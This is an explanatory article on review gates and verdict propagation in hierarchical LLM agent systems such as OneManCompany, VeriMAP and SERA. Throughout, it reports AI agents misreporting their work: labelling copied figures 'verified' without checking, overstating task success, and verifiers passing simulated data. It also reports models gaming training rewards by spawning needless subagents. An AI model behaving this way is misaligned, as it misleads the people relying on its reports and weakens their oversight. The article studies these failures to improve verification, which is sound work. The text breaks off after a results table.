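# Accept-or-redecompose review in hierarchical LLM agent systems, and how verdicts travel up the task tree

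## Task trees of language-model agents and where review enters

A hierarchical agent system is a group of programs, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that divide a task too big for any one of them. One program splits the task and hands out the parts. Others carry out the parts or split them again, and a reviewer gives each result a verdict of accept or reject. The rest of the system builds on accepted results, but after a rejection the system may divide the task differently. Yu, Fu and colleagues call this the accept-or-redecompose cycle in *From Skills to Talent* (2026), and they built their OneManCompany system around it.

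Review is meant to catch errors that agents would otherwise pass to one another, as happened in the Failure-First project, which uses a team of agents in its own research. The project's file of headline figures listed 17,311 results as graded by a language model and 220 as ungraded, and presented both numbers as verified. When an operator compared them with the live database, the true counts were 10,944 and 6,342. According to Failure-First's *Verification hallucination in multi agent systems*, agents had copied the numbers from earlier agents and added the word "verified" without checking anything. Database row counts are easy to check, yet the wrong numbers passed from agent to agent until a person looked. This is one project's account of one incident, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

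### Agents, subagents and decomposition

A language model by itself turns input text into output text. To make it an agent, developers add a harness, a program that gives the model a task and some material, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a file or running a command, and adds the results to its next input. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the work is finished or a limit on time or money is reached. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness acting in a workspace of files, applications and records. The model's input at any moment is called its context, which has a maximum size.

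Delegation is another action in the agent's loop. The parent writes an assignment, and the harness starts a new agent, called a subagent, with its own context. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, recommends giving each subagent a clear scope, saying which assignments can run in parallel, and specifying what each subagent should return, such as a summary or a recommendation.

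*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent can be as capable as its parent. Each subagent has its own workspace, tools and planning step and can start subagents of its own, down to a default depth of three. For one document with 1,772 entries and 536,000 tokens, the parent wrote a script that ran a subagent for each entry in parallel. On Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark of questions about such documents, the system scored 81.36%, against 71.75% for a single coding agent on the same model. The parent received only the subagents' collected output, not their reasoning or tool calls, so it could judge their work only by the results.

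Repeatedly splitting a task produces a task tree, with the whole task as its root. A task that an agent has split is a parent, its parts are its children, and a part that an agent carries out without further splitting is a leaf. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, compare this splitting, called decomposition, to the "divide and conquer" strategy in algorithms. Some systems in their survey fix all the subtasks at the outset. This keeps the subtasks close to the original task, but one bad step can make the plan fail unless the system can revise it. Other systems set one or two subtasks at a time and adapt to what they find, but may drift from the goal over a long run. One way to revise a plan is re-decomposition, in which a system discards one split and makes another.

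### Reasons to split a task

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) lists three situations in which several agents do better than one: a crowded context, work that can run in parallel, and specialisation.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, examined 193 runs of single agents on command-line tasks and had another model mark which earlier steps each sampled step needed. Over a run, the history grew from about 5 steps to about 30, while the needed steps grew from 1.4 to 3.0 and their share of the history fell from 33% to 14%. A subagent keeps some of the unneeded material out of its parent's context. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-support agent hands an order lookup to a subagent, which reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that matter.

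Parallel work mostly improves coverage, since several subagents can search different parts of a question at once, but the extra computation often makes the whole run slower than a single agent's. An agent with more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging tends to confuse similar operations, and specialised agents with short tool lists avoid this.

In Anthropic's tests, splitting a task among several agents used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as giving an equivalent task to one agent, and the results can be worse. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with three existing multi-agent methods, all on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the single agent solved 77.11% and the teams solved between 69.07% and 73.09%. The teams did better on AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assignments, scoring 62.83 to 67.18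 against the single agent's 62.25. Yuan, Wu and colleagues explain that each step in command-line work depends on many earlier ones, so splitting the work separates steps that depend on each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but that coordination gets much harder when they depend on each other's work.

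It seems sensible, then, to split a task only when the work requires it. Shen and colleagues' system starts every task with one agent, which may ask for a split if it can point to something it has already observed. On 15 command-line tasks that the system chose to split, it solved 7 with splitting and 3 when the researchers switched splitting off. On 24 software tasks, the figures were 15 and 10. The samples are small, but the comparisons use reruns of the same tasks.

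### Two kinds of link

Xu and colleagues use the example of an agent updating a business report throughout their survey. The analysis and the charts are both parts of the report, but the charts also depend on the analysis, so the agent has to complete the analysis before it revises the charts. A task tree needs to record both relationships. An "is part of" link joins a child task to the parent it helps complete. A "must wait for" link joins two tasks, often siblings, when one cannot start until it has the other's result.

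Designers distinguish subtask links from dependency links under various names. In the graph of Shen and colleagues, an edge runs from a task either to one of its subtasks or to another task whose verified result it requires. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI reasoning, calls its edges "decomposes_to" and "depends_on". If a step fails its check, all steps that depend on it automatically become invalid, and auditors spend no effort on those steps. Dependency links must never form a circle, because every task in the circle would wait forever. The rule-based controller in Shen and colleagues' system refuses any split that would create one.

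A wrong result spreads up "is part of" links into the parent's result and eventually the root's. It also spreads sideways along "must wait for" links into the tasks that depend on it, even if other agents carry out those tasks correctly.

How much protection a dependency between tasks gives depends on what the later task waits for. *UFO3* (2025), a system that spreads work across several devices, lets a task wait until another task has finished, until it has succeeded, or until some stated condition holds. Waiting for success requires a verdict on the finished task.

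### Where the verdict enters

A child that stops work usually reports that it is done, and the report can be wrong even when tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues unfaithful claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstate the success of the task. One agent raised the default number of results in a search service from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page still requested 100 at a time, so the new default never took effect. In a database case, two tests passed and the agent said all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code returned before ensuring that the required indexes existed.

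With a review gate, an agent that marks a task "done" is requesting a review, and no other task may use the result until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewer can be the parent, another agent, a program such as a test suite, or a person. Anthropic advises giving a reviewing agent the result, clear acceptance criteria (the stated conditions the result must meet) and tools to check it with, and says the agent doesn't need the history of how the work was done.

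In the system of Shen and colleagues a child asks for verification when it believes it has finished. The controller runs whatever executable checks the child's acceptance criteria contain. If they pass, a model in a new session goes through the criteria one by one and cites evidence for each. Several things hang on its verdict:

- **Whether dependent tasks may start.** A waiting task becomes ready once every result it needs has passed review, and those results go into its context.
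- **Whether the parent can finish.** When its children have passed, the parent resumes, puts their results together and faces a review against its own original goal. For the root that goal is the user's request.
- **Whether the task is due for another split.** After a rejection the child first gets the reviewer's comments and a chance to repair the work. If the whole approach fails, the parent can try a different one.

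A judgement with no such consequences may change nothing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of agents handling a security incident, in which the lead isolated the wrong machine. The analyst, whose process records pointed to another machine, objected explicitly, but the lead refused to change the target. In the end, the analyst's own record still listed the wrong machine as contained.

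Agents in failed runs often ignore evidence of this sort. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. In the larger of the study's two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, early enough for most of the work to build on it. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample contains only failures, the study cannot show how often such evidence prevents one.

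Agents that aren't required to check their work also check it late. In the single-agent runs of Shen and colleagues, verification took up at most 14% of the output and peaked in the final segment. Runs in the top third for verification passed 74% of the time, compared with 36% for the bottom third. Some of that gap may exist because easier tasks leave more room for checking. A gate at least moves the check to the point where one agent passes a result to another.

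### The four outcomes of a review

A result is correct or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct result** | Other tasks use good work (share β) | The system discards or repeats good work (share 1 − β) |
| **Wrong result** | The error spreads (share α) | The error stops here (share 1 − α) |

The true acceptance rate, β, is the share of correct results that the reviewer accepts. The false acceptance rate, α, is the share of wrong results that the reviewer accepts. As conditional probabilities:

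β = P(accept | correct)  and  α = P(accept | wrong)

Each rate describes one row of the table. The share of accepted results that are wrong depends on both rates and on how often the agents get the work right. A reviewer that accepts everything has α = β = 1, and one that rejects everything has α = β = 0. Review provides information only if the two rates differ, and a useful reviewer has β well above α.

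A false rejection wastes work and may lead a parent to abandon a sound way of splitting the task. A false acceptance lets the error pass to other tasks, though it may not reach the final output. Experts auditing 32 failed runs for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, found that 17 of the final reports drew conclusions or recommended actions that the benchmark forbids. The other 15 omitted the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted.

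A single α can also hide differences between kinds of error. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their failed runs, where the underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 garbled handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. A reviewer that repeats the calculations might catch a wrong decision but miss an invented input, so its α depends on the mix of errors that reach it. Estimating either rate also requires someone to judge which results were correct, and those judgments can be disputed. The *DMAIC-Bench* experts confirmed 39 of 40 of the benchmark's "no-go" labels but only 16 of 20 "go" labels.

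### A sales report with six leaves

For example, a team of agents might have to write a company's annual sales report. The root of the task tree is the report, its three children are the data, the analysis and the text, and each child has two leaves.

| Child | Leaf | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Export the year's orders from the database | nothing |
| Data | Remove duplicates and refunded orders | the export |
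| Analysis | Add up sales by region | the cleaned orders |
| Analysis | Compare the totals with last year's | the regional totals |
| Text | Write up the findings | the totals and the comparison |
| Text | Write a one-page summary | the findings |

Suppose the agent cleaning the orders fails to remove the refunds, and the reviewer accepts the file. The regional totals come out too high, the comparison shows growth that never happened, and the summary clearly describes that growth. The four later leaves are still correct, because a leaf is "correct" here if it does its own job properly on the input it receives. The report can be right only if all six leaves are correct.

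Each attempt at a leaf is correct with probability 0.7. The reviewer accepts a correct result with probability β = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability α = 0.2. These values are made up for the example and are the same for every leaf.

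## A complete accept-or-redecompose loop: the OneManCompany system

A user would request the annual sales report from OneManCompany by typing one sentence. Yu and colleagues modelled the system on a human firm, with the user as CEO and agents as all the staff. The founding staff are a chief operating officer (COO), an executive assistant, a human resources manager and a chief sales officer. The human resources agent can recruit more agents from an online catalogue with the user's approval, and these may run on different models and harnesses. According to OneManCompany's *Task Management*, an undated page of the project's documentation, the assistant passes each request to a suitable agent, and the COO splits complex requests into a task tree.

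The loop has three stages, called Explore, Execute and Review. In Explore, a supervising agent decides how to split a task and which employee gets each part. In Execute, the employees do the work. In Review, a supervisor accepts or rejects each result, and a rejection sends the system back to Explore.

Each task in the tree has a description, an assigned employee, a status, a result and a running cost. A supervisor can split a task, assign it, recruit someone for it, review it, or start a new iteration of the whole project with a different strategy. The supervisor is a language model that chooses among these actions by reasoning over the state of the project and the employees' past performance, not by applying a formula.

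### One task from start to finish

A task can be in one of nine states. The last column of the table follows the sales report's leaf task of removing duplicates and refunded orders.

| State | Meaning | The cleaning task |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The task has not started | The export has not passed review yet |
| Processing | An employee is working on it | The agent is removing refunds |
| Holding | The task has paused for input or for its own subtasks | The agent has asked which refunds count |
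| Completed | The employee has finished, but there is no verdict | The agent has handed in a file |
| Accepted | A supervisor has approved the result | The COO has approved the file |
| Finished | The task is closed | The file is in the archive |
| Failed | The attempt did not succeed | The agent ran out of time |
| Blocked | A task that this one waits for has failed | The export failed |
| Cancelled | The system has dropped the task | The export failed beyond repair |

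The rule for when a task v may start is the system's review gate:

ready(v) ⇔ v is pending, and every task that v must wait for is accepted or finished

A status of "completed" isn't enough. Each employee works on one task at a time and takes the first ready task in its queue.

If the cleaning task fails permanently, the system cancels every task that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the sales report example, it cancels all four later leaf tasks.

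### The verdict and what the system records

The reviewer is usually the agent that owns the parent task, or the COO. Often the same agent also split the task and wrote the assignment. If the COO left refunds out of the assignment for the cleaning task, it may well miss them again when reviewing the file.

For each reviewed task v, the system records three things:

g(v) = (q, c, φ)

Here q is the verdict (accept or reject), c is the cost so far, and φ is the task's status. These records pass from the tree's leaves to its root. The verdict is binary, so a file with one leftover duplicate gets the same "reject" as a useless file.

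Verdicts also have effects after the project ends. The COO collects the reasons for rejections, the number of retries and the costs, and turns them into feedback for each employee and written procedures for later projects. Every three projects, the human resources agent assesses each employee, partly on how often its work passes review. An employee that fails three assessments in a row goes on an improvement plan, and the system removes it after another failed assessment. A reviewer that rejects good work could therefore lead the system to remove a capable agent.

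A parent's status follows from those of its children:

- A leaf is resolved if it is accepted or finished.
- A parent is resolved if all its children are resolved.

One unresolved leaf therefore keeps every task above it open, which makes the rule stricter than a majority vote or an average score. The rule is meant to stop the system from silently dropping a subtask.

### What follows a rejection

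When a reviewer rejects a result, Yu and colleagues' system tries a new split under the same parent, with information from the failed attempt in the supervisor's context. After rejecting the cleaned file, the COO might divide the data task into three leaves instead of two, with separate leaves for duplicates and refunds.

The rule for resolving parents doesn't quite fit this. It requires every child to be resolved except system tasks, such as review requests. The rejected leaf is still a child of the same parent, so under this rule it would keep the parent unresolved even after every new leaf had passed. The system must somehow remove or exempt the old branch, but Yu and colleagues don't explain how.

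OneManCompany's task management documentation describes a milder response to rejection, in which the task goes back to the same employee with feedback. *Task Lifecycle States*, an instruction file for agents whose tool names match OneManCompany's, describes a rejected task moving from completed to failed and then back to processing. Neither document mentions splitting the task again. The paper also includes a retry, but for work that hits an error before review. The system adds the error to the agent's next prompt and, after a set number of attempts, hands the task to a supervisor, who can reassign it.

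These accounts could both be right if the employee revises first and the supervisor changes how the task is split only when revision fails, as in Shen and colleagues' system. Or they may describe different versions of the software. A bare "reject" isn't enough to choose between revising the work and splitting the task differently, because it doesn't distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly.

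### A rejected fighting game

In the paper's most detailed example of a rejection, a person rejected the work. The CEO asked for a browser-based street-fighting game with smooth animation and gave the email address of a human evaluator. The COO assigned the artwork to an art agent and the code to a developer agent, which waited for the artwork. The art agent drew the character standing, walking, kicking and being hurt, and the developer agent built a playable game from the images.

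The evaluator found that the animation frames displayed incorrectly. The art agent had delivered sprite sheets, which are single images containing several frames, and nobody had cut them up properly. The assistant and the COO discussed the complaint and, rather than make a one-off fix, created a new skill that let the art agent slice sprite sheets with a program. The art agent then reprocessed all its images, and the developer rebuilt the game.

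The rejection changed the plan by adding a skill and redoing the artwork, but the division between art and code stayed the same. It also suggests that the internal review had failed. Under the start rule, the developer could begin only after a supervisor had accepted the images, so if the system followed it, a supervisor accepted the faulty sprite sheets. The error then passed into the game and reached the evaluator. Yu and colleagues report that the system delivered the second version, but not what the evaluator thought of it.

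### Limits on the loop

Three limits keep the loop from running forever:

- After three rounds of review, the system escalates a task to a higher supervisor.
- A task that runs for more than 3,600 seconds fails.
- If the total cost of all tasks exceeds the budget, the project pauses.

Users can change all three. OneManCompany's *Vessel + Talent System* also lists a setting for how deep subtasks may go.

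Yu and colleagues first define the review limit for each task, but later describe it as a limit on reviews per parent. If each task had its own counter, the new tasks created by each split would start from zero, and the COO could keep splitting the same parent without reaching three reviews. The budget would then have to stop the loop. With one counter per parent, the third round would trigger escalation however the COO had split the work.

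### How it differs from Monte Carlo tree search

Yu and colleagues compare their loop to Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs use to choose moves in games such as Go. The search repeats four steps:

1. It follows a promising line of play, using a formula that favours moves with good results so far and moves it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a new position to the tree.
3. It estimates the value of that position, classically by playing quick simulated moves to the end of the game. This is called a rollout.
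4. It passes the result back to every position along the line and updates their averages.

After thousands of repetitions, the averages show which moves tend to win.

OneManCompany also grows a tree step by step and uses evaluations to decide where to go next. But a language model picks the next split instead of a selection formula, and every attempt is real work that takes time and money, so there are no rollouts. Supervisors give verdicts along the way, before anyone knows whether the finished product is good, and no reward is passed back from the end.

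This last difference affects how the system handles mistakes. In Monte Carlo tree search, the average value of a move that looks good falls as the move loses games. In OneManCompany, a wrongly accepted file stays accepted even if the sales report turns out to be wrong. Correction has to come from outside, usually from the CEO, who can reject a split, add requirements or order a new iteration. The supervisors then see the history of the previous iteration, though their models don't change. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a good result depends on the person's judgement and isn't formally guaranteed.

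### What the guarantees cover

The design makes seven guarantees. Four concern scheduling: the links never form a circle, each employee runs one task at a time, scheduling the same task twice has no effect, and a task becomes ready as soon as everything it waits for is resolved. The other three are that cancelling a task cancels everything that depends on it, reviews lead to escalation after a fixed number of rounds, and the system restarts interrupted tasks from the pending state after a crash.

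Together with the time and cost limits, these are meant to ensure that every run ends. This holds only if the programs that carry out the work respect the timeout, so a tool that hangs and ignores it could keep a run from ending. If every task below the root is closed or blocked and the root is still unresolved, a detector marks the project as failed, which also counts as a proper end.

The seven guarantees do not cover whether results are correct. A reviewer that accepts everything (α = β = 1) would satisfy all of them, and its projects would finish sooner.

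Another of the paper's case studies contains a small example. The CEO asked for an article about the week's most popular AI agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents researched, wrote and emailed it in under ten minutes for about $4.48. Yu and colleagues checked every link and star count by hand and found them accurate, but the article gives the number of projects as 15 and lists only 14. The error is trivial, but it shows that a run can contain mistakes even when every task ends in the right state.

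### Parents that pass without a review

Yu and colleagues call the explicit review between completed and accepted a critical part of the design, but parent tasks skip it. Once all of a parent's children are resolved, the parent moves automatically through completed, accepted and finished. This may resolve its own parent, and so on up to the root.

Read literally, this means only leaves get a verdict. In the sales report, supervisors would review the six leaves, but nobody would review the data, the analysis or the text as a whole, or the finished report. In Shen and colleagues' system, by contrast, each parent also gets its own review.

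The documentation gives several different accounts:

- In *Task Lifecycle States*, a parent "auto-completes and reports upward" when its subtasks have passed. "Completed" there means awaiting a verdict, so a higher supervisor could still reject the parent.
- OneManCompany's task management page requires manual acceptance for whole projects. The COO reviews the employees' work, the assistant reviews the COO's, and the CEO gives final approval. But single-step tasks are "auto-accepted on completion", which is nearly the reverse of the paper's arrangement.
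- In OneManCompany's *Architecture*, the agent that handed out the task checks the result against the acceptance criteria, the assistant does a final quality check, and the CEO gets a notification.

The documentation is undated and may describe an earlier version, so we can't tell from it which account matches the system that Yu and colleagues tested. The difference matters because, under automatic promotion, the whole is checked only if someone makes that check a leaf. The documentation's sample tree for a puzzle game includes such a leaf, a testing task that waits for both the artwork and the game logic. A final "polish and ship" task waits for the testing. If the COO left out the testing task, all the parts of the game could pass without anyone playing it.

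### The PRDBench result

Yu and colleagues tested OneManCompany on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects from more than 20 fields. Each project starts from a product requirements document, and scripts evaluate the finished software. The system gets the document once and receives no feedback or outside help. The researchers compared its results with scores already published for twelve other systems. The table shows OneManCompany and the four best of those twelve.

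| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| OneManCompany | 84.67% | $345.59 |
| Claude-4.5 with a minimal harness | 69.19% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 with a minimal harness | 62.49% | not reported |
| Codex | 62.09% | not reported |
| Claude Code | 56.65% | not reported |

OneManCompany beats the next-best system by 15.48 percentage points and costs about $6.91 per project. Yu and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of tasks completed, but 84.67% of 50 tasks is 42.3, which is not a whole number. The score is probably an average that gives partial credit, not the share of projects that fully worked.

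The models differ between the systems. OneManCompany's hired employees included a software engineer and an architect running on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus a code reviewer. Its founding agents used a version of Gemini Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. Some of the lead over Claude-4.5 may come from the newer Claude model. The lead over Claude Code alone is larger, at 28 points, but that baseline's model is not listed in the comparison. If the COO gave the verdicts, as designed, a small model was supervising the work of a larger one, which makes it harder to assume that review produced the gain.

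Without cost figures for the other systems, it is impossible to tell whether they would have matched OneManCompany on the same budget. A single agent with $6.91 to spend on each project could make several attempts or test its work for longer.

OneManCompany may also have learned during the test. It hired its three employees at the start of the first project, and its employees normally keep notes from one project to the next. If they did so here, the later projects benefited from the earlier ones, an advantage that an agent starting afresh each time would not have. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they cleared the notes.

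The OneManCompany paper credits the result partly to the review gate, which it argues limits the spread of errors, along with the changing task tree and the mix of agents. But the experiments include no version without the gate, and the paper lists the contribution of each component as an open question. It also doesn't report how many results the supervisors rejected, so the 50 projects may have involved many new splits or none.

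## Acceptance criteria fixed before the work starts

A reviewer needs criteria to judge a result against. If the parent agent writes only an instruction, such as "clean the orders", the reviewer must decide what counts as clean and may decide differently from the agent that did the work. For example, the instruction doesn't specify whether to remove refunded orders.

For the same leaf of the sales report, the parent could write four acceptance criteria:

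- No order number appears more than once.
- No fully refunded order remains.
- Every other order in the export is still in the file.
- The columns have the same names and formats as in the export.

A short program can test all four criteria by comparing the file with the export. The third is easy to forget, but without it an empty file with the right column headings would pass. Writing the list also makes the parent decide what to do with partly refunded orders, which the instruction left open. Here they stay in the file.

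If the parent writes the criteria before the child starts, nobody can fit them to whatever the child delivers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further with "contract-first decomposition", a rule that allows delegation only if the result can be verified precisely. As *DelegateEval* (2026) describes the rule, an agent should keep splitting a task that is too subjective or complex to verify until a test, a proof or another suitable method can establish that each part is complete. For example, "Write up the findings" is hard to check as a whole, but a program can check that every figure in the text matches the regional totals. The clarity of the text remains a matter of judgement, however finely the parent splits the task.

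### Checks written by the planner

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared specific acceptance criteria with bare instructions. In their system, VeriMAP, a planning model splits the task and writes checks for each subtask before any work starts. It writes short Python programs to check exact requirements and plain-language tests for another model to apply to the rest. A result must pass every check. In the comparison system, a general-purpose reviewer with the same tools judged each result using only the subtask's instruction.

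With GPT-4.1 as the planner, VeriMAP did better on all five benchmarks. The margin was 0.6 points on questions about news articles and about 12 points on both olympiad mathematics and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, of which the researchers used 74 for testing. Some of this improvement may come from VeriMAP's fixed formats for passing results between agents rather than from the checks.

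In one of the mathematics problems, a specific check caught an error that the general reviewer missed. The task was to determine whether there is a number x that is never a solution of (1+a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a+2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. In both systems, the working agent rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both numbers as answers. Only 2 is right, because at x = −2 the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every a. The general reviewer saw only the rearranged step and accepted both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation on to the next step with a Python check attached, and the check caught the error.

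On BigCodeBench-Hard, the comparison system solved 28.38% of the tasks, and its reviewer wrongly passed 71.62%. These add up to 100%, so the reviewer seems to have accepted every wrong program. That would also explain why replanning, which only a rejection can trigger, did not improve the system's score there. With stricter criteria, VeriMAP wrongly passed only 22.97% of tasks but wrongly failed 21.62%. If those are also shares of all 74 test tasks, it accepted 17 of 44 wrong programs and rejected 16 of 30 correct ones.

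The advantage also depends on the planner. On the news questions, where nearly all the checks were in plain language, VeriMAP scored 10.0 points below the comparison system with o3 as the planner and 14.4 below it with Claude Sonnet 4.

### A target, a change and a test

A robot can carry out a movement without any error message and still leave the cup on the table, so designers of robot systems have to define completion explicitly. In EMERGE-Policy, a system by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a main agent turns an instruction into subgoals with three parts:

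subgoal = (target, change, criterion)

The target is the object to be changed, the change is what should happen to it, and the criterion is the condition that shows the change has happened. For the cleaning leaf, the target would be the order file, the change would be removing duplicates and refunds, and the criterion would be the four conditions above. After each subgoal, a separate verification agent compares the observed outcome with the criterion and returns a judgement and the evidence for it.

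Fang and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured the effect on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and wording. The full system succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% without the component that scores progress and outcomes against the criterion. That component also compares the predicted results of possible movements before the robot makes one, so the difference isn't all due to checking finished work. Removing the agents that monitor each subgoal and verify it afterwards lowered the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

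*Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the completion test from the subtask. A subtask consists of an instruction, a step limit and the robot skill to use. The test comes from a library of verification skills. Each skill specifies when it applies, what evidence it needs, how to check that evidence and how to reach a verdict. The verdict is "completed", "ongoing" or "failed". "Ongoing" covers cases where the evidence is still insufficient, so the verifier needn't guess. After the last subtask, the verifier also checks the original goal. In one run, the system had marked the step of lifting a container over a blue cube as complete without confirming it. The final check showed that the goal was unmet, and the system found the false record and repeated the step.

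Goal2Skill can also revise its tests. One task requires a robot to swing a cube from right to left three times and then press a button. At first, the system counted swings by the steps of its own plan, and the count drifted from the actual movements. The revised test counts a swing only when the cube has reached both sides in the right order. Before adopting a revision, the system replays it on recorded runs. Goal2Skill still succeeded in only 56% of episodes, compared with 94% for a rival that keeps a sample of past camera frames.

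### Pass or fail at every node: Recursive Agent Optimization

Developers can also use verdicts on subtasks to train the model that does the work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the root task, training discourages a child's good work when the tree fails.

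Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, give every node of the task tree its own reward. Their method, RAO, trains a single model that acts as the root, every parent and every leaf. A node's reward is

R = s + λ × (average s of its children)

Here s is the node's own success, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. A node without children gets no bonus. Suppose λ is 0.4. If the export in the sales report succeeds but the cleaning fails, the data task fails too, and its agent earns 0 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. If everything succeeds, the agent earns 1.4.

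The bonus has to use the children's average success. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed, and after 40 steps the success rate fell sharply.

In TextCraft-Synth, a game in which agents make items from recipes whose ingredients they may have to make first, a program can check whether each subtask passes or fails. For questions about long documents and for web research, Gandhi and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini as a judge. Its instructions cover the method as well as the answer, so it must fail an agent that finds the right answer in a document by text matching without reading it, and an agent that merely forwards its whole assignment to a subagent.

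In a TextCraft-Synth experiment, models trained with a separate reward for each node succeeded on 89% of tasks, compared with 79% when every node received the root's reward. RAO uses these per-node verdicts only during training. It has no review gate, so when the trained system runs, a parent receives whatever its children return.

### A frozen rubric: Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents

Lyu, Li and colleagues (*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, 2026) object that a pass or fail can't distinguish a clean solution from a barely adequate one, that judging every node takes a lot of compute, and that neither verdict shows whether the parent chose the right subtasks. Their method, SERA, starts from RAO and trains one model to split tasks, solve them and write the criteria for judging them.

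When a parent delegates a subtask, it writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. SERA then freezes the rubric, so neither parent nor child can change it once the work has begun. When the child finishes, the same model in a separate call reads the record of the work and the final state, and produces two things:

- **A completion gate g**, which is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't.
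- **A score c for each criterion**, between 0 and 1.

The child's score is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, multiplied by the gate:

s = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Suppose the parent had given the four criteria for the cleaning leaf the weights below, and the child removed the duplicates but left every refund in the file.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
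| No order number appears more than once | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| No fully refunded order remains | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Every other order is still in the file | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The columns match the export | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | **1.0** | | **0.6** |

The child scores 0.6 if g = 1, even though its file would ruin the report, and 0 if g = 0. Lyu and colleagues define the gate by whether the child completed the subtask, and their examples of failure are running out of steps and producing no usable output. This child did hand in a usable file, so the value of g depends on how strictly the model interprets "completed". A weighted sum lets good marks on minor criteria make up for failure on an essential one, whereas VeriMAP would reject the file because it requires a result to pass every check.

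During training, SERA uses the score as the child's reward and never converts it into an accept-or-reject verdict. The root's reward comes from the environment, which checks the finished task.

### Training the model to write better rubrics

A model that writes and applies its own rubrics could earn high scores by writing easy ones. Lyu and colleagues reward rubric writing based on an outside check on the subtask rather than the outcome of the whole task, because the rubric writer and the worker share the same weights and could learn to inflate scores together.

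At a delegation point, they copy the state of the environment and run the same subtask eight times. A program or an external judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the frozen rubric scores them all. For every pair in which attempt i succeeded and attempt j failed, the loss is

loss = max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

where δ is the margin by which the success should outscore the failure. The rubric's reward is minus the average loss over all such pairs.

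Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the failed attempt is the file with the refunds, which scored 0.6. Another attempt passes the outside check but changes a date format, so it loses the last criterion and scores 0.9. The loss is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.2. If the parent had put a weight of 0.7 on the refunds and 0.1 on each of the other criteria, the failure would have scored 0.3 and the success still 0.9. The loss would then be zero, because the gap between the scores would exceed the margin. This training pushes the model to put weight on the criteria that separate success from failure. A rubric so easy that every attempt gets full marks would have a loss of 0.5 on every pair.

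### Credit for splitting the task

SERA rewards each act of delegation by the share of the tree's leaves that lie under it:

reward = R × (leaves under the delegation ÷ leaves in the whole tree)

R is the root's result. If the sales report succeeds, delegating the analysis earns 2/6, because two of the six leaves lie under it. If the report fails, every delegation earns 0.

The measure treats all leaves as equal, which Lyu and colleagues list as a limitation. Splitting the analysis into four leaves instead of two would raise its share of the leaves from 2/6 to 4/8 for the same work. RAO's bonus for the number of successful children failed because it rewarded extra subtasks in a similar way, although Lyu and colleagues' measure also requires the whole task to succeed.

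Every 20 training updates consist of 16 for solving tasks, 2 for splitting them and 2 for writing rubrics.

### What the training achieved

Lyu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, on two synthetic benchmarks, TextCraft-Synth and TextWorld-Sync. TextWorld-Sync is a text-based cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen and may have to wait for the only knife or stove. No program can check its subtasks, so an external language model judged the attempts used for rubric training. A program checked the final result on both benchmarks. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

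| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO, pass or fail for each node | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| RAO plus practice in writing rubrics | 72.47% | 45.62% |
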